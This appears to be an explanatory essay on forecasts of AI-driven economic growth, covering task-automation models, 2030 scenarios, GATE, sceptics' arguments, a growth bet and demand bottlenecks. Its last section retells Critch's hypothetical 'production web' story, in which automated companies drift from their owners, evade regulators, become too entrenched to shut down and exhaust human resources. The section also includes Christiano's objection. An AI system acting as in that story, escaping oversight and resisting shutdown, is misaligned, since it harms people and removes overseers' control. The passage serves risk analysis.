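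The table shows how high output can go, but growth depends on how fast the share of tasks done by humans shrinks. Once an economy reaches its limit, it can grow only if the workforce grows, people get better at their tasks, or machines take over more of them. At σ = 0.3, each halving of the human share raises the limit 2.7-fold. If the share halves every 41 years, roughly the past pace in Jones and Tonetti's data, the limit rises by about 2.4% a year. The share would have to halve every 3.8 years for output to grow by 30% a year, and every 17 months for output to double every year, as it does in Binder's fully automated economy.

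### What automation has added to growth

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks that each industry has always needed, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each one by various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

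Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much faster in two steps. First, they take the part of productivity growth that makes labour more effective, which was 2.3% a year. Machines had left people with fewer tasks to cover, and this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. That leaves roughly −0.1% a year for people getting better at individual tasks, together with every other source of improvement. Second, they look at total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra workers, better education and extra capital don't explain. It rose by 1.2% a year, and capital earned 35% of income on average, so

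1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × gap

Machines improved at their tasks faster than people did at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year when calculated from unrounded figures. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti studied separately, this gap ranged from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computers and electronics. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

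These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast machines took over tasks. If the true rate was half the estimate, the minimum gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The choice of σ matters less, with values from 0.1 to 0.5 giving gaps of 2.2 to 6.2 points. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 because most studies of substitution between capital and labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that substitution between tasks must be harder than that, since those values also reflect firms automating more in response to high wages.

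They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and advanced mathematics are hard for people but easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people but hard for machines. If this pattern holds, many of the last tasks left to humans will be physical.

### Slow and fast projections

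To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. How fast this cycle runs depends mainly on how quickly machines improve.

If machines improve at the rate seen in private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or 3% of tasks always stay with people.

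In the fast projection, every industry improves as quickly as the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. The simulation starts this acceleration in 2020, which did not happen in the real economy, so the total time of about 40 years is more meaningful than the dates. Jones and Tonetti see the two projections as extremes and expect something in between.

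They have since revised the fast case. In slides from a May 2026 talk, Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about the same work, reports a σ of 0.2 and growth of 13% by 2040.

Tasks that stayed human permanently would prevent an explosion, but the economy could still grow a great deal first. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If that share fell to 3% and stayed there, the formula with σ at 0.3 implies that the limit on what today's workforce could produce would rise about 14-fold. After that, output per person would grow only as fast as people improved, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

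### Weak links in research

Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research, which also consists of many tasks. Someone has to choose a question, do the calculations, build the equipment, run the experiment and interpret the result. If AI does the calculations instantly, the project still takes as long as the other steps take.

The formula for m therefore also implies a limit on how much research a given number of people can do. If a fifth of research tasks stay human and σ is 0.3, AI can multiply their research at most tenfold. The software feedback loop in Chan and colleagues' calculation has no such limit because AI does all the research. A small share of human tasks would not prevent a large burst of progress, but the burst would end unless AI took over those tasks too.

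Automation that continues at a steady pace can also produce steady growth. If the human share of research tasks shrinks by 2% a year, the amount of research rises by about 2.9% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research has to grow by 3% for ideas to grow by 1%, so ideas grow by roughly 1% a year. This may help explain why American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even though electricity, engines and computers took over one task after another. Aghion and colleagues accept that growth could still explode if AI fully automated both research and the production of goods.

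### The dispute over pace

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model is a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation, but he objects to how it sets the pace for the future. He was responding to the January version, in which Jones and Tonetti expected output in 2040 to be only 4% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

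In the model, each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. A discovery that made robots 10% better at welding would also make them 10% better at looking after children. Coey expects companies to direct research towards the tasks that hold production back, because the rewards are largest there. Jones supports this expectation in slides that describe weak links as scarce and earning high returns. Firms in the model switch to machines when wages rise, but nobody directs research at the scarce tasks.

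Coey also points out that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI that improves AI has no separate effect. He would add digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invested in them. He also doubts that relationships fitted to data from past decades will hold when AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually explodes if the strength of the whole feedback loop is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow projection and 2.06 in the fast one. Slightly easier research would push the slow projection over the threshold: research would have to grow by 2.8%, instead of 3%, for ideas to grow by 1%. But this would make little practical difference, because with growth starting at 2% a year, their rough formula puts the explosion more than two thousand years away. An explosion within 20 years would take a feedback strength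 of about 3.5. Coey's changes would therefore have to be large, and he doesn't estimate their size. He concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

The March version addresses part of the criticism by adding the fast projection. It still spreads ideas evenly over all tasks, and it uses the computer industry's record from 1987 to 2017 to represent AI.

Bayesian Investor thinks the pace of automation determines the outcome and that σ hardly matters once the weak links are no longer human. The formula largely supports this emphasis on pace. Halving the human tasks raises the limit on output twofold at σ = 0 and fourfold at σ = 0.5, but the halving might take four years or 40. Until now, most machines have done a narrow range of tasks, so automating another task usually meant developing another machine. AI that transfers what it learns could take over many tasks at once.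 Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labour around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

Some weak links might disappear without anyone automating them. In an earlier essay on cost disease, Coey (2025) argued that when one sector improves much faster than another, people have a strong incentive to find substitutes for the slower sector's output. For instance, most people now hear string quartets on recordings. But Coey admits that software can't literally replace a house.

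### If one task in twenty stays human

Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would do little to slow an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. This is the table's figure for m = 5% and σ = 0, the least favourable value of σ. Binder thinks people would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then.

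Extending his estimates of the transition from today's economy gives some idea of how long they would have. He estimates that energy output would double in about four years and again in another two. If each later doubling took a year to a year and a half, output would reach 20 times its present level in roughly eight to ten years. That is a long time in AI research, but many engineering problems have taken longer to solve.

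The 20-fold figure also holds only if almost everyone can do the remaining work. If the last 5% consisted of difficult electrical repairs that only a quarter of the workforce could learn to do, production could grow only fivefold before electricians ran short, and training them would take time. AI could ease the shortage by guiding less skilled workers through the repairs. Coey similarly suggests that machines may make people better at bottleneck tasks, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model machines can only replace people.

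Which tasks stay human also affects how much they slow growth. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several more decades people will comfort dementia patients at night, rewire renovated buildings, teach kindergarten, negotiate delicate deals and play professional sport. Their model combines everything into a single output, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers limits the whole economy. In the economy Binder describes, the same shortage would hardly affect physical output, because a steelworks with no human workers doesn't need kindergarten teachers. Electrical work is a more serious problem for his argument, because factories and power stations need wiring too.

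Some industrial tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2018 chapter, argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation always creates new bottlenecks that only people can solve. His evidence comes from past innovations, none of which could learn new tasks as a person does, so it applies less to AI that can. In a more recent example, Charles Jones notes that people still do most of the driving more than 20 years after the 2005 driverless-vehicle race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At that pace, the eight to ten years in Binder's scenario might not be enough, although his engineers would have far more capable AI to help them.

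Better technology would not remove a human task that exists only because the law requires it. If every new power line needed a licensed engineer's approval, the number of engineers would limit construction even after AI could do the checks perfectly. This would slow construction much more if the law required the engineer to visit each site in person than if one engineer could approve a hundred AI-checked designs a day.

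### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Jones and Tonetti's data can't show whether recent AI has changed the pace of automation, because their series end between 2017 and 2023. In those data, machines took over human tasks across private business slightly more slowly after 2000 than before, but the rate rose substantially in software. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, any lasting effect of current language models would probably take years to appear in figures for employment, output or productivity. So the lack of a clear jump in the national statistics is weak evidence for either side.

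The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage. Studies of writing, customer support, programming, accounting, law and translation found that AI cut the time to complete a task by 15% to more than 50%. But a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time is still doing the task, so these productivity gains don't show how many tasks no longer need a worker.

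In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but according to Jones there are now more radiologists, and they are paid more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and AI that speeds up one part can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because AI can take over their whole job.

The strongest sign of a faster pace comes from AI research. By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development that still needed closer human involvement fell from 99% to 74% in the five months to August 2026. At that pace, the share would halve in about a year. The same pace throughout the economy would be more than fast enough for output to double every year at σ = 0.3. However, the figures cover one company's work, nearly all of it done on computers, and AI may have taken over the easiest parts first. People also still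 supervise the AI's work, and that supervision could become the weak link.

Physical work has changed less. Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, which is real progress on the kind of handling that is hard for machines (Moravec's paradox). Rewiring an old building is much harder, because every wall is different and a mistake can start a fire. About 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, far too few to affect national output however capable they were.

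*AI and Scale* (2026), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives a reason why even capable AI might spread unevenly. Training a system for a particular task has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over many more uses than a small one. For computer vision, the study projects that automation will reach 23% of American firms by 2035. These firms would be mostly large and would employ 60% of workers. That is rapid, but the other 40% would still work in firms where automation did not pay. The projection depends on the cost of adapting AI to each task, so it would be too low if robots could learn a new job from a few demonstrations.

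## Forecasts for the next fifteen years

In the scenarios for the US economy that the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, growth also depends heavily on how often firms use AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in the year to January 2030. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios and think today's data rule out none of them. Other forecasts are further apart. In the default version of GATE, a model from Epoch AI, the economy grows by 23% in 2027. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect an explosion in what AI can do. These forecasts differ at least as much because of how people use AI and invest in it as because of how capable it becomes.

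### From capable AI to GDP

Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups. About 62% have cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, and AI can do or speed up some of their tasks. The others, such as electricians and builders, do work that AI doesn't touch. The gain in productivity depends on how many tasks AI can help with, how often people use it on them, and how much it improves each one. In the substantial scenario, the rough calculation is

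0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. The 0.6 is labour's share of income. AI can help with 30% of workers' tasks, people use it on those tasks 40% of the time, and each use brings a gain of 0.45, a logarithm that corresponds to a 57% rise in productivity.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' tasks that AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
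| How often people use it on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain from each use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI does the task alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Each of the first three inputs is at most about three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but multiplying them together makes AI's effect on productivity about 20 times as large.

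Productivity accounts for about 3 of the 8.3 percentage points in the substantial scenario. Most of the rest comes from extra capital. When AI does a task alone, a firm needs computers instead of a worker, so the return on capital rises and people invest more. By 2030 the capital stock is 14% larger than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario it is 56% larger, which adds more to GDP than higher productivity does.

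A 56% increase in the capital stock is hard to believe. The model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the increase would take extra investment worth about two years of GDP, nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That is roughly half of GDP every year, on top of the quarter or so needed anyway to replace worn-out capital and support ordinary growth. Even the substantial scenario requires extra investment of about 13% of GDP a year, more than four times the share now going into data centres. Korinek and colleagues don't work out how much people would have to save, partly because foreigners could finance some of the investment. If capital responded to higher returns only a third as strongly as they assume, the gain in the extreme scenario would fall from 32% to 21%.

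Growth is still speeding up when the scenarios end, but in this model it could not speed up forever. Suppose AI eventually did all cognitive work at no cost and everyone moved to the other 38% of tasks. By the formula for tasks that stay human, output per worker could then rise about sevenfold (1/0.376²) with σ at 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use. Further growth would depend on new ideas, or on robots, which the model leaves out.

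New ideas add little to growth before 2030. The model assumes that research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI helps research only by making the economy richer. In the extreme scenario, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but that would take decades, and the increase by 2030 is only 0.6%. The equations don't include a feedback loop in which AI research produces better AI. Korinek and colleagues count any such progress in the gain they assume for each task, and they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

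Korinek said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it". A survey of nearly 11,000 US adults shows how much slow adoption can hold back growth. The median respondent expects AI to be able to help with 44% of all tasks by 2030, close to the extreme scenario, but expects people to use it on only 40% of those tasks. The model produces a median growth rate of 5.3% from the respondents' answers.

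### GATE and the missing $25 trillion

In GATE, investors decide how much to spend on automation now based on what it will be worth later. Their money buys chips and better algorithms, which supply more AI labour. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so it can be worth spending a great deal to automate their jobs sooner. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best level of AI investment in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Americans spent only $219 billion on computing for AI that year, according to the newsletter *Import AI 459*. US spending had more than doubled in each of the previous two years, but even at that pace it would take over five more years to reach $25 trillion.

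With so much investment, growth in GATE passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of them. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, AI can also help with 30% of tasks, yet growth is 5.4%. People in that scenario use AI on fewer than half of the tasks it could help with, while GATE doesn't explicitly include slow adoption or the need for robots. Weak links don't explain the difference, because tasks are nearly as hard to substitute for one another in GATE (σ is about 0.6) as in the Institute's scenarios.

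Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, so they added frictions to see what would lower it. In one variation, AI developers capture only part of the value they create and therefore invest less, though initial investment barely changes. In another, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks. Together, these changes reduce initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The last variation assumes that nobody who loses a task to AI moves to a different one, which makes the remaining human tasks scarcer.

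Frictions slow the acceleration but don't prevent it. With every friction included in the model, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth passes 30% at around full automation.

The results are better evidence of what AI investment could do than of when it will happen. Even the cautious investors in GATE commit 15% of world output to AI, far more than real investors did. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap, but they suggest that real investors may fear regulation or taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or follow one another. They also take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. In other respects, the growth GATE predicts could be too slow, because the model leaves out general improvements in technology and the kind of software explosion that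 Chan and colleagues calculate.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5%

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. If machines replace workers, a standard textbook model can produce it with ordinary-looking numbers. They doubt that the real economy will meet the conditions for this, and suggest growth of 4 to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline.

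One recommended way to forecast growth is to think first about how rich people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich by then requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1% a year for the remaining ten. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence of how fast AI could make the economy grow, because people judge whether a tenfold increase is believable by their experience of economies in which people do most of the work.

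The main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
3. The output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and technology improves explosively.

Fast automation looks doubtful over the next few years. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that AI use is "wide but shallow". Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. They estimate that people used it only 10% of the time on tasks it could help with, because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement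 on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the example of medical scans, which AI reads more accurately than most radiologists. A hospital that wants to rely on AI for this still has to satisfy device regulators, malpractice law, insurers and state licensing boards.

Fifteen years leaves much more time to overcome such obstacles. According to AI Frontiers, electricity took 40 years to spread and computers took 20. AI could also do some of the compliance work itself. Double-digit growth may not require automation throughout the economy. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of workers' tasks, none of them in manual occupations.

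Cyber incidents matter less for growth than their cost might suggest. If attacks begin to cost the economy 3% of output every year, growth falls by about three percentage points in the first year and then recovers, because the share of output lost stays the same. Attacks that destroyed 3% of all capital every year would do more lasting harm, as if machines wore out faster. That harm would be serious for an economy growing at 12% a year but minor for one that doubles every year. The greater danger may be that attacks make firms unwilling to trust AI with their factories and power stations, which would slow automation.

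Very fast growth doesn't strictly require an explosion in research. The automated economy Binder describes doubles every year without any new inventions, and new ideas contribute almost nothing to the extreme scenario's 15.4% growth. Automated research may still matter for reaching such growth within fifteen years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

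The odds depend heavily on the number of conditions. If each condition had a 60% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 8% of the time, but if only three were needed, all three would hold 22% of the time. They aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate most jobs quickly would probably be good at research too. Moll and Imas's argument is stronger when it relies on the conditions about spending and investment than when it simply counts things that could go wrong.

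### The bet

Moll has bet on slow growth, though with a higher threshold than 10%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person (counting only humans) is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from a year or more before. The bet measures growth from this earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

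| Expects fast growth | Stake | Expects no such year | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these odds, the bet breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen should accept if they think the chance is higher, and Moll and Ho should accept if they think it is lower. The stakes rise with inflation. If MacAskill wins, his winnings go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

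The bet doesn't test everything Moll and Imas claim. If GDP per person grew by 12% every year until 2033, Moll would win the bet but would have been wrong about double-digit growth. In the extreme scenario, the fast-growth side would win early, around the start of 2030, because the scenario's continuous rate of 15.4% is equivalent to a rise of about 16% per person over the year.

### When goods double and GDP doesn't

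Even if factories doubled their output every year, GDP might grow much more slowly. Suppose that machine-made goods account for 20% of spending and their quantity doubles in a year, while everything else grows by 2%. GDP then grows by

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 2% = 21.6%

Now suppose that the goods become so cheap that people spend only 5% of their money on them. Another doubling adds far less:

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.9%

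If the goods' price fell by 60% a year and other prices stayed the same, the share would drop this far in six to seven years. By then the factories would be making about 80 times as much as at the start. Output counted in cars or kilowatt-hours would still be growing at the same explosive rate, but GDP growth would have dropped by two-thirds. In Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don't*, the Nobel laureate Michael Spence similarly warns that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics.

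In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Coyle (2026) thinks that most economic studies of AI focus too much on how much more people could produce, and that few consider what the extra output would be for. Electricity transformed the economy, yet generating it is now only about 2% of UK GDP, and printing is 0.5%. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way as people spend more on human relationships and handmade things. This is a good reason to expect spending to move away from AI, but it doesn't show how soon, and the whole economy could grow very quickly first.

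So far, spending on AI computing has risen as a share of GDP. Between 2023 and 2025, US computing capacity for AI more than tripled each year, according to *Import AI 459*, while spending on it rose about 2.4-fold a year. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but buyers wanted so much more of it that total spending still grew faster than GDP. The share will fall only when buyers stop responding to lower prices by buying proportionally more.

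GDP also includes machines that firms buy from one another. If owners kept reinvesting, as they do in Binder's economy, GDP could grow almost as fast as physical output, even once consumers had all the cars and furniture they wanted. It is less clear why the owners would keep building factories.

### Who buys the output

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has published a version of this objection. In the October working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment and shrink the consumer market that makes AI innovation profitable. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes how this could stop growth while the technology was still improving.

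When a firm automates a task, the wages it used to pay become income for the owners of capital. Workers spend most of what they earn on goods and services, whereas owners invest much of their income in more AI. In a simple example of how far production and consumption could diverge, workers spend everything they earn, and owners spend a quarter of their income and invest the rest.

| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Consumer spending | Investment |
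|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| After automation | 200 | 20 | 180 | 65 | 135 |

Output has doubled, but shops sell slightly less than before. Investment has more than quadrupled, and much of it adds capacity to serve customers who are buying less.

Firms that look ahead will notice before they invest that automation can shrink their market by reducing wages. If a shoe company spends $10 million on a system that saves $1 a pair, it profits only if it sells more than 10 million pairs. If it expects its market to shrink to 8 million pairs, it won't automate the task, even though it could. Other companies make the same calculation, and productivity stops growing. Each would benefit if the others kept paying wages, but none has a reason to do so on its own.

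An older form of the argument predicts that the economy would shrink. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that full automation would ruin a mass-market economy because the workers who lose their wages are also its customers. The BIS version is more careful because it requires only a growing gap between what firms could make and what they expect to sell.

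How serious the gap becomes depends on who receives the income and what they do with it. If the owners in the example spent half their income instead of a quarter, consumer spending would rise from 80 to 110. Governments could also tax some of the gains and give the revenue to people who would spend it. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI.

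Demand from workers might not fall much before 2030. Labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45% in the extreme scenario, but the economy is so much larger that total labour income stays almost the same. Owners of capital receive the whole gain. A shortage of customers would come later, if machines kept taking over work and nobody redistributed the income. Korinek and colleagues can't say what would happen then, because their model leaves out how falling demand would affect firms.

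Investment could also replace consumer spending. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, firms sell everything they produce to one another and nothing goes to consumers. This shows that such an economy is possible, but its owners would need a reason to keep investing instead of consuming. They might plan to consume much more later, as the Ramsey model assumes, or they might want wealth for the power it brings.

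Rivalry between states would provide a stronger motive, and production would then depend more on what governments want than on what consumers want. A government that fears falling behind can order power stations, robots and weapons without expecting consumers to buy anything, and its purchases count towards GDP.

The demand argument is therefore persuasive about private firms that make things for consumers, but much less so about an industrial race. It still implies that double-digit growth would depend on a political choice, either to share out the income from automation or to direct a large part of GDP into industry for reasons other than profit from consumers.

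### What the 2026 figures can settle

US GDP grew at an annual rate of about 3.2% over the second and third quarters of 2026. That is faster than the 2% that Korinek and colleagues assume for an economy without AI, but they don't claim that AI made the difference, and two quarters of data are too few to show it. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin from January, finds that AI investment already accounts for a substantial share of economic growth. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it.

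Evidence on productivity is weaker. In July 2026, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) still described AI's contribution to productivity as potentially large but "uncertain and uneven" across industries and countries. It also warned that AI raises demand and supply at once, making the figures harder for central banks to interpret.

These numbers count against GATE's default path, which would require growth to rise from about 3% to 23% within a year. They don't help distinguish between the other forecasts. Korinek and colleagues start every scenario from the same mid-2026 figures, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5% over the next 15 years, which is also compatible with a few quarters at 3%. AI Frontiers judged in May that the sceptics were "winning on points", but noted that people who predict explosive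 growth were not making a claim about 2026.

Investment data don't settle the question either. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate how much growth would justify technology companies' current spending. Their estimates range from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth in total by 2030. The lower figure is above the 1.6% gain in the modest scenario, and the upper one is well above the 32% gain in the extreme scenario. These estimates also reflect companies' expectations, which could be wrong.

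AI use should give an earlier signal than GDP. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, AI performed or helped with about 1.4% of workers' tasks in mid-2026. If reach and use follow the curves in their model, that share will be about 2% at the end of 2027 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7 to 8% in the extreme one. Statisticians would have to count tasks as well as firms, because many surveys count a company that uses AI for one email a day the same as one that uses it for everything.

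Wages will be harder to interpret. AI Frontiers suggests that if copywriters' pay falls while that of nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up, AI is automating only the easier tasks, which would support the sceptics. But in the extreme scenario, wages outside the cognitive occupations, including those of electricians and builders, are 34% higher by 2030 than they would have been without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5% lower. A sharp rise in electricians' pay could therefore mean either that AI had stalled at the easy tasks or that it had automated so much office work that the economy was growing by 15% a year.

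## Automated companies that trade mainly with each other

Binder assumes that companies in his fastest-growing economy sell everything they make to one another. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition might push companies towards something similar without anyone planning it. In his story, automated companies form a "production web" in which they supply each other and need nothing from anyone else, and humans eventually go extinct. Paul Christiano, who took the gradual side in the argument with Yudkowsky, objected in the comments that competition doesn't explain why such companies would stop serving their owners.

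### From management software to a closed supply chain

The story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Several technology companies sell versions of it. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle conflicts. It takes over one level of management after another, sometimes including the chief executive, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

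The most automated companies also negotiate faster, and over time they trade more with each other. They include materials suppliers, property companies, builders, utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can operate without outside companies. One then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

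At first people get plenty of cheap goods. Banks run by humans are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Lawsuits fail because the main test in competition law is whether consumers benefit, and consumers seem to be doing very well. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended, and people depend on them too much, for anyone to shut them down. Industry gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

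In one variant of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom. Both variants end the same way as the original. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

A review posted under the story objects that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. This is a good reason to expect automation to spread slowly through the whole economy, but a weaker objection to the production web, which could keep growing while less efficient companies carried on as before.

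The web needs a complete supply chain, however. Critch's list of industries doesn't include chipmakers, but robots need chips, and the most advanced chips need ASML's machines. Until automated companies could make both the chips and the machines, they would still depend on outside suppliers and their human specialists.

### How long the story takes

Critch also describes a much faster version, which he calls a flash economy. A company releases bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and people use the software to set up automated organisations that arrange deals for a share of the profits.

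| Stage | Slow versions | Flash economy |
|---|---|---|
| The software spreads | No dates | Dozens of automated organisations by day 60 |
| Automated businesses become central to the economy | "Over time" | Deals with almost every major company by day 150 |
| Machines take over physical work | "Within a few years" | Construction starts within six months, and housebuilding reaches 100,000 houses a day by the end of month 12 as robots replace carpenters |
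| Factories build more factories without limit | Not described | From the start of year two |
| People run out of essential resources | "Eventually" | "Eventually" |

The only length of time given in the slow versions is the few years it takes to replace the workers, and no growth rate is given. These versions also don't depend on a sudden jump in AI ability. The first software is a breakthrough, but several competing companies sell it, and automation then spreads from one kind of work to another. The engineering software was hypothetical in 2021, but AI systems now write code for their own successors. The hardest step is replacing every builder and repair worker with robots, which Critch covers in part of a sentence.

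Critch's flash economy story does depend on a jump. By day 90, many of the automated organisations can predict and influence human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. A month later, they have designed most of the machines they will use. In year two, each new factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so the number of factories doubles every six to nine hours. That is more than 20 times as fast as any power system Binder could design would double. Critch takes no position on how fast the story could happen in reality.

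*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the production web scenario with a faster start. In its version, an automated steelmaker starts buying only from automated suppliers "within months" because delays cost money. Such a fast switch is plausible if other suppliers already have steel or ore to sell. Building new mines and steelworks takes longer, even if the companies negotiate quickly.

The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much growth would speed up if deals took less time. Suppose an economy would double in about ten months if new capital started work immediately. If factories take 18 months to enter service, it doubles in about 20 months. If automated companies cut six months of negotiation and paperwork from that delay, it doubles in about 17 months.

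### Where the proceeds go

Christiano agreed that competition would make companies produce a lot and reinvest heavily, but denied that this determines what happens to the proceeds. An AI is aligned with its owners if it reliably tries to do what they want. A company run by such an AI would also be fully automated, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible. But it would use its wealth to provide food, houses or clean water when its owners wanted them. If oxygen were running short, it would put as much effort into securing oxygen as it had put into building factories.

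Critch replied that companies that seek only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that also have other goals. If one company pays its owners a dividend and another reinvests everything, the second grows faster.

Christiano thought this effect was too weak to matter for a very long time. He gave the example of an owner who saves 95% of income in an economy where the average is 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, the owner's share of it has fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is actually smaller, about a third:

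| Share of income the owner saves | Growth in the owner's wealth | Owner's share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 75% | 1,100-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

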